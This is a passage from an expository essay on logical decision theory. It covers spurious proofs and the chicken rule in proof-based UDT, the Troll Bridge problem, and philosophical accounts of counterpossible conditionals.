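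Slepnev also built an agent that a helper program misleads. The agent accepts any valid proof that an action is best and takes that action. The helper searches only for a proof that action 1 is best, with a payoff of 5, although the alternative would yield 10. If the helper found this proof, the agent would take action 1, and the conclusion would be true. So by Löb's theorem the proof exists, the helper finds it, and the agent gets 5. Nesov commented that a helper like this could make the agent take any action. Checking that a proof is valid therefore doesn't protect the agent from whoever chose which proof to look for.

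The argument still works if the agent is slightly uncertain about the situation. Suppose it is 95% sure that the bills are real and thinks that otherwise both are worthless. The $5 is then worth $4.75 on average and the $10 is worth $9.50. An agent that looks for proofs about these averages can follow the same seven steps with 4.75 in place of 5, because step 4 relies only on what the agent does, not on what the bills are worth. Uncertainty about its own action would interfere with step 4, but as the case of the cosmic rays showed, a small chance of acting differently doesn't guarantee a sensible estimate of what would follow.

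### The chicken rule

Nesov's remedy was to make the agent do whatever it proves it will not do. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calls this "playing chicken with the universe". His agent has three steps:

1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. (If some action has no such u, give up.)
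3. Take the action with the highest u.

Suppose PA proved that this agent would not take the $10. In step 1, the agent would then take either the $10 or another action that PA had proved it would not take. Either way, PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only truths, it never proves that the agent will avoid one of its options, and the agent always reaches step 2.

Slepnev first wrote that PA would be inconsistent in such a case, but changed this to "unsound", meaning that it proves something false, after a reader objected. Consistency, a weaker assumption than soundness, is enough if the agent has no oracle and checks every proof up to some length, because PA can then prove each step of the agent's calculation. If the agent found a proof that it would not take an action and then took that action, PA would also prove that the agent took it, and so would be inconsistent. With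 an oracle, PA can't always prove each step, so the argument needs soundness.

The rule removes the spurious proof in the problem with the bills. PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10" from the world's code. If it also proved "A() = 10 → U() = 0", the two would imply that A() is not 10, and the agent never has a proof of that. The agent therefore finds only a utility of 10 for the $10 and only a utility of 5 for the $5, so it takes the $10. Slepnev uses the same argument to show that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the prediction is perfect.

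We could work out what the agent will do, though the agent is not supposed to be able to, because we assumed that PA proves only truths. PA, the system in which the agent reasons, can't prove this about itself. The agent's choice is fixed, and someone who trusts PA can predict it, but it can't be proved within PA.

### Which search orders are safe

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, asks whether an agent could do without the chicken rule. For each action, the agents go through the possible utilities in a fixed order and keep the first one that PA proves for that action. They then take the action with the highest of these utilities. The agents have an oracle and know their own search order.

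Suppose that such an agent checks the value 0 first for both bills and takes the $5 if there is a tie. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, it also proves that taking the $10 yields 0, so the agent keeps 0 as the value of the $10. The value it keeps for the $5 is at least 0, so it takes the $5. Therefore, if PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, the agent doesn't take it. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent won't take the $10. The argument doesn't depend on the value of the $10 bill, so the agent would take the $5 even if the other bill were worth a million dollars.

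Now suppose that the agent checks the highest possible utility first for both bills. If PA proved that the agent would not take the $10, the agent would assign the $10 the highest possible utility. It would then take the $10, or the $5 if PA had also proved that it would not take the $5. In either case PA would have proved a falsehood. PA proves no falsehoods, so no such proof exists, and the agent finds only the genuine utilities and takes the $10.

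For agents of this kind, Benson-Tilsen shows that the choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the utility the agent checks first for each action. The only search order that guarantees the best result, whatever the payoffs are, is one that starts every action at or above the highest possible utility. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, because if PA proves that the agent won't take an action, the agent immediately assigns that action the first utility it checks, and so would take it. The result covers only agents with one fixed way of searching, in worlds where PA can prove what each action leads to, so it doesn't show that every agent needs the chicken rule.

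Proof-based UDT already goes through outcomes from best to worst, so it has this protection without a separate rule. If PA proved that the agent would avoid some action a, it would also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent would then return either a or another action that provably leads to that outcome. If PA is sound, the agent can't return a, because that would falsify the proof that it avoids a. It would return the other action and get the best outcome, so a spurious proof can't leave it worse off.

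### Advice for a program that always returns Low

This protection works only if the agent running the search is evaluating its own options. Soares and Fallenstein consider a world in which the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and a program that always returns Low. If someone uses proof-based UDT to find the best action available to this program, the answer should be High.

The search starts with the best outcome, 3. If Med comes before High on the list of actions, the search looks for a proof of "A() = Med → U() = 3". PA can prove from the program's code that it never returns Med. Anything follows from a falsehood, so PA proves the conditional, and the method recommends Med. The method would give the right answer if High came first, but only because of the order of the list.

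The chicken rule can't help, because the program that returns Low does not follow it. One could reply that such a program has no options, so there is no right answer about what would happen if it acted differently. Soares and Fallenstein consider this possibility, asking whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent. But if simple programs have no options and complicated ones do, we need a way to tell which programs are which, and PA can predict many complicated programs too. The method stops one kind of agent from proving the conditionals that would mislead it, but the example suggests that it doesn't explain what it means for an action to have a consequence.

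### When the better predictor gets $1

The agent can also do badly when all of its proofs are genuine. In a game that Slepnev described in 2011, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly, while the human knows only that UDT agents are very good predictors.

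The human expects the agent to predict whatever number the human writes and choose its best response, so the human writes 9. The agent proves that the human writes 9, and from this it proves that writing 1 yields $1 and writing any other number yields nothing. It therefore writes 1 and gets $1, while the human gets $9, even though only the agent can predict the other player. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that more predictive power can harm an agent.

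1 is the best possible reply to a 9, but the human wrote 9 because of a belief about how the agent thinks, and might well have written 5 against an opponent known to insist on an equal split. The human formed this belief from a general description of UDT, without calculating what A() returns. So the human's number is the same in all of the agent's proofs, and the agent treats it as fixed.

A similar problem can arise in Newcomb's problem if the agent is better at predicting than the predictor is. The forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* describes a model in which the agent proves that taking one box yields $0 and does not prove that it yields $1,000,000. The agent's formal system can't prove that the predictor's is consistent, and the post allows that taking both boxes may be right in that case. An agent that reasons by proof therefore does well against predictors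 whose reasoning it can connect to its own output, but not against every predictor that is right about it.

### Other repairs

Several people have tried to get rid of spurious proofs without the chicken rule. An early version of the agent searched only for proofs up to a certain length. Slepnev objects that the description of the world doesn't determine what the limit should be, and if the limit is too high, the spurious proofs return.

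A reader of Slepnev's post suggested ignoring a conditional if its shortest proof works by showing that its "if" part is false. This seems to describe well what is wrong with "if I take the $10, I get nothing", but the length of a proof depends on the details of the formal system. Slepnev replied that he could make the test fail by altering the system so that some proofs become longer than others. The test would then depend on the order in which the agent goes through proofs, which is what caused the problem with the bills in the first place.

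Another idea is to accept only conditionals that hold whatever program takes the agent's place. "Whoever takes the $10 gets $10" follows from the world's code without any information about A(), so no fact about the agent's choice can have produced it. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would evaluate actions correctly in the simple worlds of the paper. But the agent would need a description of the world with its own place marked, and Slepnev points out that it isn't given one. If the code also contains a twin of the agent, someone has to mark the twin's place too. The repair loses the main advantage of searching for proofs.

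Adding randomness has the same difficulty. Suppose the agent acts at random with some tiny probability and compares average payoffs given each action. Every action is then possible, so the agent can't prove that it won't take one of them. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor runs a copy of the agent. If the agent and the copy make their random choices independently, the agent's one-boxing by accident is no evidence about what the copy does, and the agent reasons like a causal decision theorist again. If they always make the same random choice, whoever linked their choices has in effect told the agent where its copy is.

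A related proposal weakens the agent's trust in logic instead of changing its actions, so that a proof that it will act in a certain way makes it only 99.9% sure that it will. This can block the argument from Löb's theorem. *pitfalls with proofs*, an essay for non-specialists, quotes Demski's objection that the fix is unprincipled. By every ordinary standard for beliefs, an agent improves by becoming more confident in what it has proved, but here that improvement would lead it to make worse choices. Defending the proposal would require explaining why the agent should stay less confident in this case alone.

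It is also unclear how to extend any of this to agents that reason with probabilities, as most agents would have to, since PA seldom settles exactly what an action leads to. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the related question of when an agent would preserve its own properties over time. It replaces proof-searching agents with agents that maximise expected utility, because Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for agents that need proofs. For choosing between actions, though, conditioning on "A() = 10" instead of deriving consequences from it brings back the division by zero. Benson-Tilsen notes that the obvious counterpart of the chicken rule, taking any action that has probability zero, may only make that probability infinitely small.

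Of these repairs, the chicken rule has the best support, because it has a proof that it works and still lets the agent find its own copies. But the agent deliberately keeps itself from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen finds this unappealing and doesn't know whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The proof also covers only worlds in which PA can prove what each action leads to, and in the Troll Bridge problem, an agent that follows the rule can still reason its way to rejecting a good option.

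## The Troll Bridge problem

An agent wants to cross a river. It can wade across or use a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll has read the agent's code and will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. Sam Eisenstat discovered the problem, and Demski wrote it up in *Troll Bridge*. The chicken rule already protects the agent against spurious proofs, yet the agent becomes certain of something very odd about what would happen if it crossed.

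In the simplest version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent's utility is 0 if it stays off the bridge, 10 if it crosses safely, and −10 if the bridge blows up. The agent uses a version of proof-based UDT, again with a halting oracle.

```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent: return -10
    if A() = cross: return 10
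    otherwise: return 0

A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10": return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 10":  return stay
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 0":  return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 0":   return stay
    otherwise: return stay
```

Almost no one doubts that PA is consistent, so it seems that the agent would get 10 if it crossed. Now let C be the sentence "A() = cross → U() = −10". We can carry out the following argument in PA.

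1. Suppose that C is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
3. Crossing can't yield both that amount and −10, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. Anything follows from a falsehood, so PA also proves that crossing yields 10.
5. The agent crosses if there is a proof that crossing yields 10. PA can check this, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
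6. PA has now proved that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
7. Therefore, if C is provable, C is true.
8. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.

(Demski's version applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A reader pointed out that this isn't valid in general. The order above avoids the problem, because step 7 no longer depends on that supposition.)

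The agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10. It can also prove that staying yields 0, so it stays.

In the problem with the two bills, the spurious proof worked because PA could prove that the agent wouldn't take the $10. Here PA can't prove that the agent won't cross, because the agent would then cross. But PA also can't prove its own consistency, so its axioms allow for it to be inconsistent. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that crossing yields 10, so the agent would cross. The axioms allow the agent to cross only in this case, and the bridge then blows up.

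### A reasonable choice for a strange reason

Demski doesn't argue that an agent that acts only on proofs should have crossed the bridge. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that the bridge is safe. Such an agent understandably takes the option it can prove something about.

Demski objects to the hypothetical "if I crossed, the bridge would blow up". The agent has no evidence that its logic is faulty, so it should at most be unsure what would happen, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up. It also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent, although PA's consistency is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on what the agent does.

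The mistake resembles the one that evidential decision theory (EDT) seems to make about the smoking lesion:

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Possible hidden fault | a lesion | an inconsistent logic |
| What the fault makes the agent do | smoke | cross |
| What else the fault leads to | cancer | the troll blows up the bridge |
| What the agent decides | not to smoke | not to cross |

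The proof-based agent treats "I cross" the way an EDT agent treats "I smoke", but uses logic instead of probabilities. In both cases, the action is a sign of a fault, and the agent avoids the action even though avoiding the action doesn't remove the fault.

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", and it avoids two weaknesses of the original. The link between crossing and inconsistency comes from the agent's own code, so the problem doesn't need statistics about smokers who decide in some unexplained way. The tickle defence also doesn't help, because if PA is consistent, an agent that reasons in PA can't prove within PA that its logic is sound.

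According to Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Eisenstat presented the problem as an argument for causal decision theory, broadly defined to include any theory with a separate notion of counterfactual. An agent using such a theory could hold the consistency of PA fixed when it considers crossing. Demski long resisted the argument because it was unclear what the correct counterfactuals about logic would be.

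### An agent that weighs the risk

An agent that can take risks has less excuse for staying. Suppose that its probabilities respect logic, so that it gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes. It chooses as follows:

- If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses.
- If its probability of staying is 0, it stays.
- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie.

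The first two lines are a version of the chicken rule, and they prevent the division by zero that is a problem for EDT. This time the troll blows up the bridge if the first line causes the agent to cross.

Suppose that PA proves that crossing yields −10, and that the agent crosses. Crossing can't have looked better to the agent, since it was certain that crossing would yield −10 and staying would yield 0. So it crossed because of the first line, and the troll blows up the bridge. Hence if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that crossing yields −10. The agent becomes certain of this, so it stays.

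The argument depends only on −10 being less than 0. Demski points out that the agent would still stay if an explosion had a utility of −0.000001. With 10 to gain, it should cross unless it is more than 99.99999% sure that the bridge will blow up. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, gives a similar example in which crossing safely has a utility of 1, and the agent initially assigns an explosion a probability of 0.0001 and a utility of −0.0001. The agent stays even though it initially estimates the expected utility of crossing at about 0.9999.

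Both complaints apply in this version. The agent is wrong about what would happen, and as a result it gets nearly 10 less than it could have. It can't be sure that its logic is sound, but it could allow for a small chance that it's unsound and still cross. The proof prevents this by replacing whatever probability the agent had with certainty.

The argument is more secure for an ideal agent than for a realistic one, which doesn't know everything that PA proves. Demski thinks the argument needs only an agent that accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. A reader objected that such an agent might cross for a good reason because it hasn't yet found the proof that crossing is bad. The step from "there is a proof" to "the agent crossed because of the first line" would then fail. One could replace "there is a proof" with "the agent finds a proof", but Löb's theorem in its usual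 form doesn't cover limited searches. Demski replied that Critch's version for proofs of limited length should fill this gap, though it takes further assumptions, since nothing guarantees that a limited search will find the right proof.

### Trying the bridge to see

The agent might learn that the bridge is safe if it were occasionally made to cross. A common way to do this is random exploration, in which an agent picks its action at random in a small fraction of rounds.

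Demski argues that exploration is closely related to the chicken rule. One can extend the rule from actions with probability zero to actions whose probability is below some small threshold, so that the agent surprises itself whenever it becomes too confident about what it will do. Random exploration has much the same effect, but chance triggers the surprising action instead of the agent's own forecast. The chicken rule makes every action logically possible for the agent, and exploration gives it some experience of every action.

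A coin toss is also a dumb reason to cross. So in this version the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring or because its probability of crossing is 0. If PA proves that crossing yields −10 in some round, the agent crosses in that round only for one of these two reasons, and gets −10 either way. Löb's theorem then applies as before.

Experience may not correct the agent, because the troll makes either belief about the bridge come true. Suppose the agent explores in 1% of rounds and crosses in half of those. If it crosses in all other rounds, it averages 9.85 per round, and the bridge blows up only rarely. If it stays in all other rounds, it averages −0.05, and the bridge blows up every time it crosses, so it sees nothing that contradicts its proof.

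Demski reports a further result about logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. An exploring agent that uses this method might cross safely for a long time, reliably getting 10 and apparently learning that the bridge is safe. Then one day it finds the proof and stops crossing, despite this record. Demski leaves the proof of this result out of the post, saying only that the case is more complicated than the others.

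An agent that learns from rewards without reasoning about logic can also have trouble with the troll. If it starts out pessimistic about the bridge, it crosses only when exploring, so it never has a good experience there. If it starts out optimistic, it crosses safely from the beginning. Demski doesn't count this as a real Troll Bridge problem because the outcome depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If the troll were changed to punish anyone who crosses without a record of successful crossings, no agent could build up such a record, and staying off the bridge would not be a mistake. In the original problem, though, it seems that the agent could just cross and be fine.

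### Shorter proofs as better guides

Troll Bridge grew out of an attempt to identify genuine counterfactual consequences by comparing proof lengths. At a workshop on decision theory, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that B is a genuine counterfactual consequence of A if the shortest proof of "A → B" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "A → not B". The conjecture gives the right answer in the simple problem with the bills, where the genuine proof about the $10 is much shorter than the spurious one. Garrabrant did not define "much shorter" and never meant the conjecture to be fully formal.

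Slepnev's example, with a long computation in the branch that pays $10, already looks like trouble for this idea, since it makes the genuine proof longer than the spurious one. But the agent there didn't have the chicken rule. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat gives a counterexample with an agent that has equivalent protection:

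```
U():
    if A() = 1 and PA is consistent:   return 10
    if A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent: return 0
    otherwise: return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10": return 1
    otherwise: return 2
```

This is essentially an earlier version of Troll Bridge, without the troll. If the agent takes action 1, PA must have proved that action 1 yields 10. PA can prove that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. But the agent gets 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA can do that only if it is inconsistent, so the agent gets 0.

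PA therefore proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0" and doesn't prove "A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0" at all. According to the conjecture, the agent would get 0 if it took action 1. Intuitively, it would get 10, or at least we should not be certain that it would get 0.

The conjecture also fails if both conditionals have proofs. Suppose the agent searches only for proofs of up to n symbols. The length of the proof of the wrong conditional then grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than n symbols, or the agent would find it and take action 1. For large enough n, the wrong conditional therefore has a much shorter proof.

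Eisenstat thinks the argument goes wrong when it infers from the agent taking action 1 that the agent's proof search must have succeeded. The inference is logically valid but "causally backwards", because the search causes the action. Intervening in a causal model avoids such inferences. Eisenstat's example suggests that deriving consequences by proof needs a similar operation, but nobody had a good one.

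*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the conjecture by adding "PA is consistent" to the axioms before comparing proofs. Together with "A() = 1", this gives a very short proof that the agent gets 10, which only requires reading the world's code. The proof that it gets 0 is longer because it uses Gödel's theorem. The axioms now contradict each other, so every statement has a proof, but proof length can still distinguish the sensible conclusions from the others. This resolves the first counterexample, but Eisenstat then found a counterexample to the revised conjecture.

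A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, builds proof lengths into a variant of logical induction, so that the agent has definite expectations about impossible situations. The resulting values are not ordinary probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events will happen. For each set of three events, consider the statement that one of those three will happen. The probabilities of these four statements must add up to 3, because whichever event happens makes three of them true. But proof lengths can give each statement a value of about 1/2, for a total of about 2. Using these values to choose actions would therefore require a replacement for the usual expected utility formula.

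### Is the agent's reasoning sane?

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent was reasoning correctly. One paraphrased its argument roughly like this: "If I crossed, I would have proved that crossing is a good idea. I would then have proved that my logic is consistent, which means that it is inconsistent. So the bridge would blow up, and I had better not cross." This sounds much less crazy than the formal version. Someone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion. Another reader accepted this inference for an onlooker but not for the agent, which they thought should consider only what its crossing would cause.

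Demski compares the agent to a chess player who could force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves, so she plays something else. She should have worked out what the move leads to before deciding that only a poor player would make it.

In the discussion that followed, Demski conceded part of this. If the player has other evidence that the move is foolish, making it may well be a sign that she will play badly afterwards. Her reasoning is bad only if she thinks the move is foolish because she expects later mistakes, and expects those mistakes only because she thinks the move is foolish. The proof-based agent arguably has independent grounds to be suspicious of crossing, because it acts only on proofs and can never soundly prove that the bridge is safe. The agent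 that weighs probabilities has no such grounds, since it could cross as a calculated risk. So the defence works fairly well for the simplest version of the problem but not for the probabilistic one.

### Does it depend on the agent's code?

A reader objected that the argument depends on arbitrary details and would fail if the last line of the agent's code made it cross. Changing that line makes no difference for the agent shown at the start of this section, because PA can prove from the world's code that staying yields 0, so the agent always stops before reaching the last line. The same reader suggested an agent that also searches for proofs of a payoff of −10, but Demski showed that the argument still works, and the reader agreed.

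Other changes to the code could block the argument. Demski answers that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on such details. The troll can also change its rule to match the agent, for example by blowing up the bridge if the agent crosses by default. The agent would then no longer seem to control the consistency of PA, but a circular argument would still lead it to reject crossing. Demski had not checked the proof for that variant in detail.

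This reply makes it harder to say when the troll is being fair. One reader proposed a troll that blows up the bridge if an agent crosses despite having proved that crossing is bad. Demski objects that this troll punishes every agent that doesn't reason from proofs, which makes staying the right answer. He thinks a "dumb reason" should be one that a decision theory's own defenders would recognise as dumb. But some defenders of proof-based agents see nothing wrong with an agent that treats the consistency of PA as depending on its choice, so they consider the original troll unfair too. Demski accepts that his case against proof-based agents rests almost entirely on this point.

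### Is the problem too hard?

The easiest response is to give up the chicken rule, since every version of the argument uses it or something like it. But then spurious proofs return, and Demski considers them much more common than trolls. He also says that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that any agent that reasons about itself may have some weakness of this kind. The weakness might rarely matter in practice. Casper discusses it as a possible flaw in very capable AI systems, but expects it to cause trouble only for a system that meets a troll able to read its source code.

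Although trolls are rare, an account of what "if I crossed" means should still give the right answer when there is one. An agent that held the consistency of PA fixed would value crossing at 10 and would get 10. It would have to keep that value even while supposing it had proved that crossing would be a disaster, which blocks the argument before Löb's theorem can apply. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski later proposed an agent of this kind, whose counterfactual expectations can differ from its conditional expectations inside such a supposition.

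## Supposing something logically impossible

Suppose Emmy is a deterministic program, A(), which returns "ten" when its input describes the two bills. What a program returns on a given input is a mathematical fact, so it is the same in every possible world. There are possible worlds where Emmy's arm takes the $5, perhaps because a cosmic ray hits her processor, but none where A() itself returns "five" on that input. So "if A() returned 'five', I would get $5" is a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose "if" part is impossible.

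Functional decision theory (FDT) needs a way to evaluate sentences that suppose something logically impossible, but it doesn't supply one. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if a deterministic program returned something other than what it returns, and how that failure would affect other programs. They aren't sure the question is meaningful. Yet people seem to reason well about some impossibilities. For example, we can imagine how the internet's cryptography would fail if P equalled NP, which roughly means that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That reasoning would still seem right if someone proved that P does not equal NP.

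### Every answer is true

Lewis and Stalnaker evaluate a counterfactual at the nearest possible worlds where its "if" part holds. If there are no such worlds, both count it as true, because nothing can make it false. So if A() cannot possibly return 'five', then "if A() returned 'five', I would get $5" and "if A() returned 'five', I would get nothing" are both true. Vacuism is the view that all counterpossibles, meaning counterfactuals with an impossible "if" part, are true.

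An agent can't rank its options with conditionals like these. To see what goes wrong, put them into Gibbard and Harper's formula, with $0, $5 and $10 as the possible outcomes. Let p be Emmy's probability that A() returns "five". If it does, the only true conditional about "five" is that she gets $5. If it returns "ten", all three conditionals about "five" are true. The same holds for "ten" the other way round, so

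U(five) = 5 + 10(1 − p) = 15 − 10p

U(ten) = 10 + 5p

The more certain Emmy is that she will take the $10, the higher the $5 scores. When p is 0, the $5 scores 15 and the $10 scores 10. The formula fails because the probabilities of the three outcomes no longer add up to 1.

### Williamson's defence

In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson (not the Williamson who wrote with Sandgren) defends vacuism as an account of what "would" means. He argues that a counterfactual's truth can depend only on what holds in the worlds where its "if" part is true. If the "if" part is impossible, there are no such worlds, so all counterpossibles must have the same truth value. The counterpossible "If whales were fish, whales would be fish" is surely true, so they are all true.

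The usual counterexample to vacuism comes from Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*. Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which is impossible. It seems plainly false that if he had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared, but vacuism implies that this is true.

Williamson thinks we reject some of these counterfactuals out of a habit that is usually reliable. We imagine Hobbes working in his room and judge that the children would not have cared. We then reject the opposite claim, because two opposite counterfactuals normally can't both be true. We make these judgments without taking into account that what Hobbes did is impossible. Williamson compares this to "every golden mountain is a valley", which sounds false but which logicians count as true because there are no golden mountains. He also thinks vacuism doesn't make counterpossibles useless.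 "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true, but nobody could have used it to shorten the proof of the theorem, because mathematicians had no way to know it was true without proving the theorem.

His best evidence comes from proofs by contradiction. Suppose p were the largest prime, and let p! be the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p. No prime up to p divides p! + 1, so p! + 1 would be prime. But it is larger than p, so it would also be composite. Mathematicians readily say that if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be both prime and composite. Anyone who wants impossible suppositions to have only sensible consequences may have to call that statement false.

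Berto, French and colleagues (2017) answer in *Williamson on Counterpossibles* that context determines what we hold fixed. We hold the rules of arithmetic fixed in the middle of a proof, so the claim about p! + 1 is true, but we can't hold them all fixed when discussing what the physical world would be like with a largest prime. Williamson objects that if context could make us stop holding arithmetic fixed, an absurd conclusion should do so, yet the argument about primes still sounds compelling.

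Berto and his co-authors also doubt that the habit explains our judgements. If it did, we would never accept two opposite counterpossibles, and we would reject one only after accepting the other. But "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" both seem true. If we change the endings to "it would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday", both seem false. In *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, Torza (2026) suggests that we avoid accepting inconsistent claims only when the supposition is consistent. In that case, the habit need not mislead us about counterpossibles, even if they are all true.

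This dispute about English matters less for decisions than it may seem. Emmy has to prefer one bill, so if Williamson is right, she needs a relation other than the one "would" expresses. If his critics are right, she still needs to know what makes one counterpossible true and another false.

### An example from computability theory

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, describes a branch of mathematics that seems to have an answer to that question for its own counterpossibles. Three problems are known to have no algorithm that solves them:

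- the validity problem: is a given sentence of predicate logic true purely because of its logical form?
- the halting problem: will a given program ever stop?
- arithmetical truth: is a given sentence about whole numbers true?

If an algorithm could solve the validity problem, another could solve the halting problem, but it doesn't follow that an algorithm could decide which statements of arithmetic are true. Mathematicians prove this by imagining a computer with an oracle, a device that correctly answers every question about validity. The computer can use those answers to solve the halting problem, but not to decide the truth of every arithmetical statement.

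Jenny argues that an algorithm for the validity problem is impossible in the strongest sense, so these claims are counterpossibles. Vacuism implies that if any one unsolvable problem had a solution, all the others would too, which would leave the theory with nothing to study. Jenny thinks philosophers should not dismiss an established science on such grounds.

A vacuist could reply that the theory is about oracles, which mathematicians can define without counterfactuals. Jenny answers that a standard textbook uses the counterfactual to explain what the definition is meant to capture. A vacuist could also reply that the theory is about strange but possible machines. For example, a machine that took one minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, and so on would finish infinitely many steps in two minutes. But such machines could solve pairs of problems where neither solution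 would yield the other, so this reading gives the wrong answers.

The example is good evidence that people can reason precisely about some impossible suppositions. It also provides a measure of nearness, since the theory already sorts problems by difficulty. Roughly, in the nearest case where the validity problem has an algorithm, so does every problem it helps to solve, but no harder problem does. But this ordering doesn't help Emmy work out what else would change if A() returned "five", because an ordinary algorithm can already compute what A() returns. Jenny's model also still makes a counterfactual true whenever its "if" part contains an outright contradiction.

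### Adding impossible worlds

Nolan's more general approach keeps the nearest-world account but adds impossible worlds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* introduces as ways things could not have been. On Nolan's view, every impossible proposition is true in some impossible world, and some of these worlds are nearer to ours than others. For example, a world like ours except that Hobbes secretly squared the circle is fairly near, while the "explosion" world, where every proposition is true, is very far away.

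Berto and his co-authors give a simple formal version. In possible worlds, "and", "or" and "not" behave as usual. In impossible worlds, the model assigns each sentence a truth value independently of the others, so "it is cold and wet" can be true where "it is cold" is false. For each sentence A and each world w, the model also lists the worlds that are like w except that A is true there. A □→ B is true at w if B is true in every world on that list.

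Suppose the list for "A() returns 'five'" contains one impossible world, where "I get $5" is true and "I get nothing" is false. Then the sensible conditional is true and the other is false, as Emmy would want. But the semantics equally allows a model with those two truth values swapped, so it doesn't determine which conditional is true.

Two laws of logic are easy to keep. If A is true in every world on A's list, then "if A were so, A would be so" is always true. If every world where A is true is on its own list for A, then A and "if A were so, B would be so" together imply B. Nolan also tentatively suggests that every possible world is nearer to ours than any impossible one. Under that condition, counterfactuals with a possible "if" part keep their usual logic.

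Emmy needs other laws that fail for some impossible suppositions. One lets us infer A □→ C from A □→ B whenever C follows logically from B. Nolan gives the example of someone who reasons that if they proved π rational they would become rich, so they would own more than five dollars' worth of property. He thinks this is reasonable, because in the nearest worlds the impossibility affects mathematics but not money. But Emmy has to reason from the output of A(), through the code of the world, to a payoff. In her case, the impossibility is in the behaviour of programs, which is what she is reasoning about.

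In this semantics, two names for the same thing also can't always be substituted for each other. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus. Berto and his co-authors accept "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus", but not "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus". Suppose that twins run the same program, which one twin's owner calls A and the other's calls B. Without substitution, nothing guarantees that if A() returned "cooperate", B() would too. Someone could add a rule that twins always match, but they would have to know which programs are twins, which brings back the problem of drawing FDT's graph.

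### How much logic to hold fixed

Nolan relies on our existing sense of similarity to judge how near a world is. Williamson discusses a more explicit measure by the philosophers Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno. For each impossible world, it counts the sentences that conflict with the relevant background facts, and it breaks ties by counting the obvious implications that the world preserves. Williamson doubts that counting will give a useful measure, especially when the two worlds being compared both contain infinitely many sentences.

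An example from arithmetic shows why nearness is hard to define. Someone asks you what 5 + 7 is, and you answer "11". If 5 + 7 were 13, it seems you would still be wrong, since 11 is not 13. Williamson argues that you would be right, because if 5 + 7 were 13, 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1. Since you gave 0 right answers, you would then have given 1. Berto and his co-authors reply that his argument holds fixed the rules for subtracting, which the supposition gives us reason to doubt. The judgment that you would still be wrong needs only the fact that 11 is not 13.

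Emmy can make the same kind of mistake. If she supposes that A() returns "five" and then runs A(), she finds that it returns "ten", and from that contradiction she can derive any payoff. To avoid this, she has to keep the code of the world while ignoring some of what she knows about her own code. People in a conversation can usually tell what to hold fixed, but a program needs someone to specify it. Impossible worlds may explain what would make Emmy's hypotheticals true, but even with a precise measure of nearness she could not compute the answer by searching those worlds one by one, because each assigns a truth value to infinitely many sentences.

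### Supposing the output before it is known

Before Emmy has worked out what A() returns, she can be unsure about it, just as she might be about a distant digit of π. She could then condition on "A() returns 'five'" as if it were ordinary news. This requires a theory of logical uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to unsettled mathematical claims. Soares and Fallenstein hoped such a theory would help with counterpossibles, but had no satisfactory one when they wrote.

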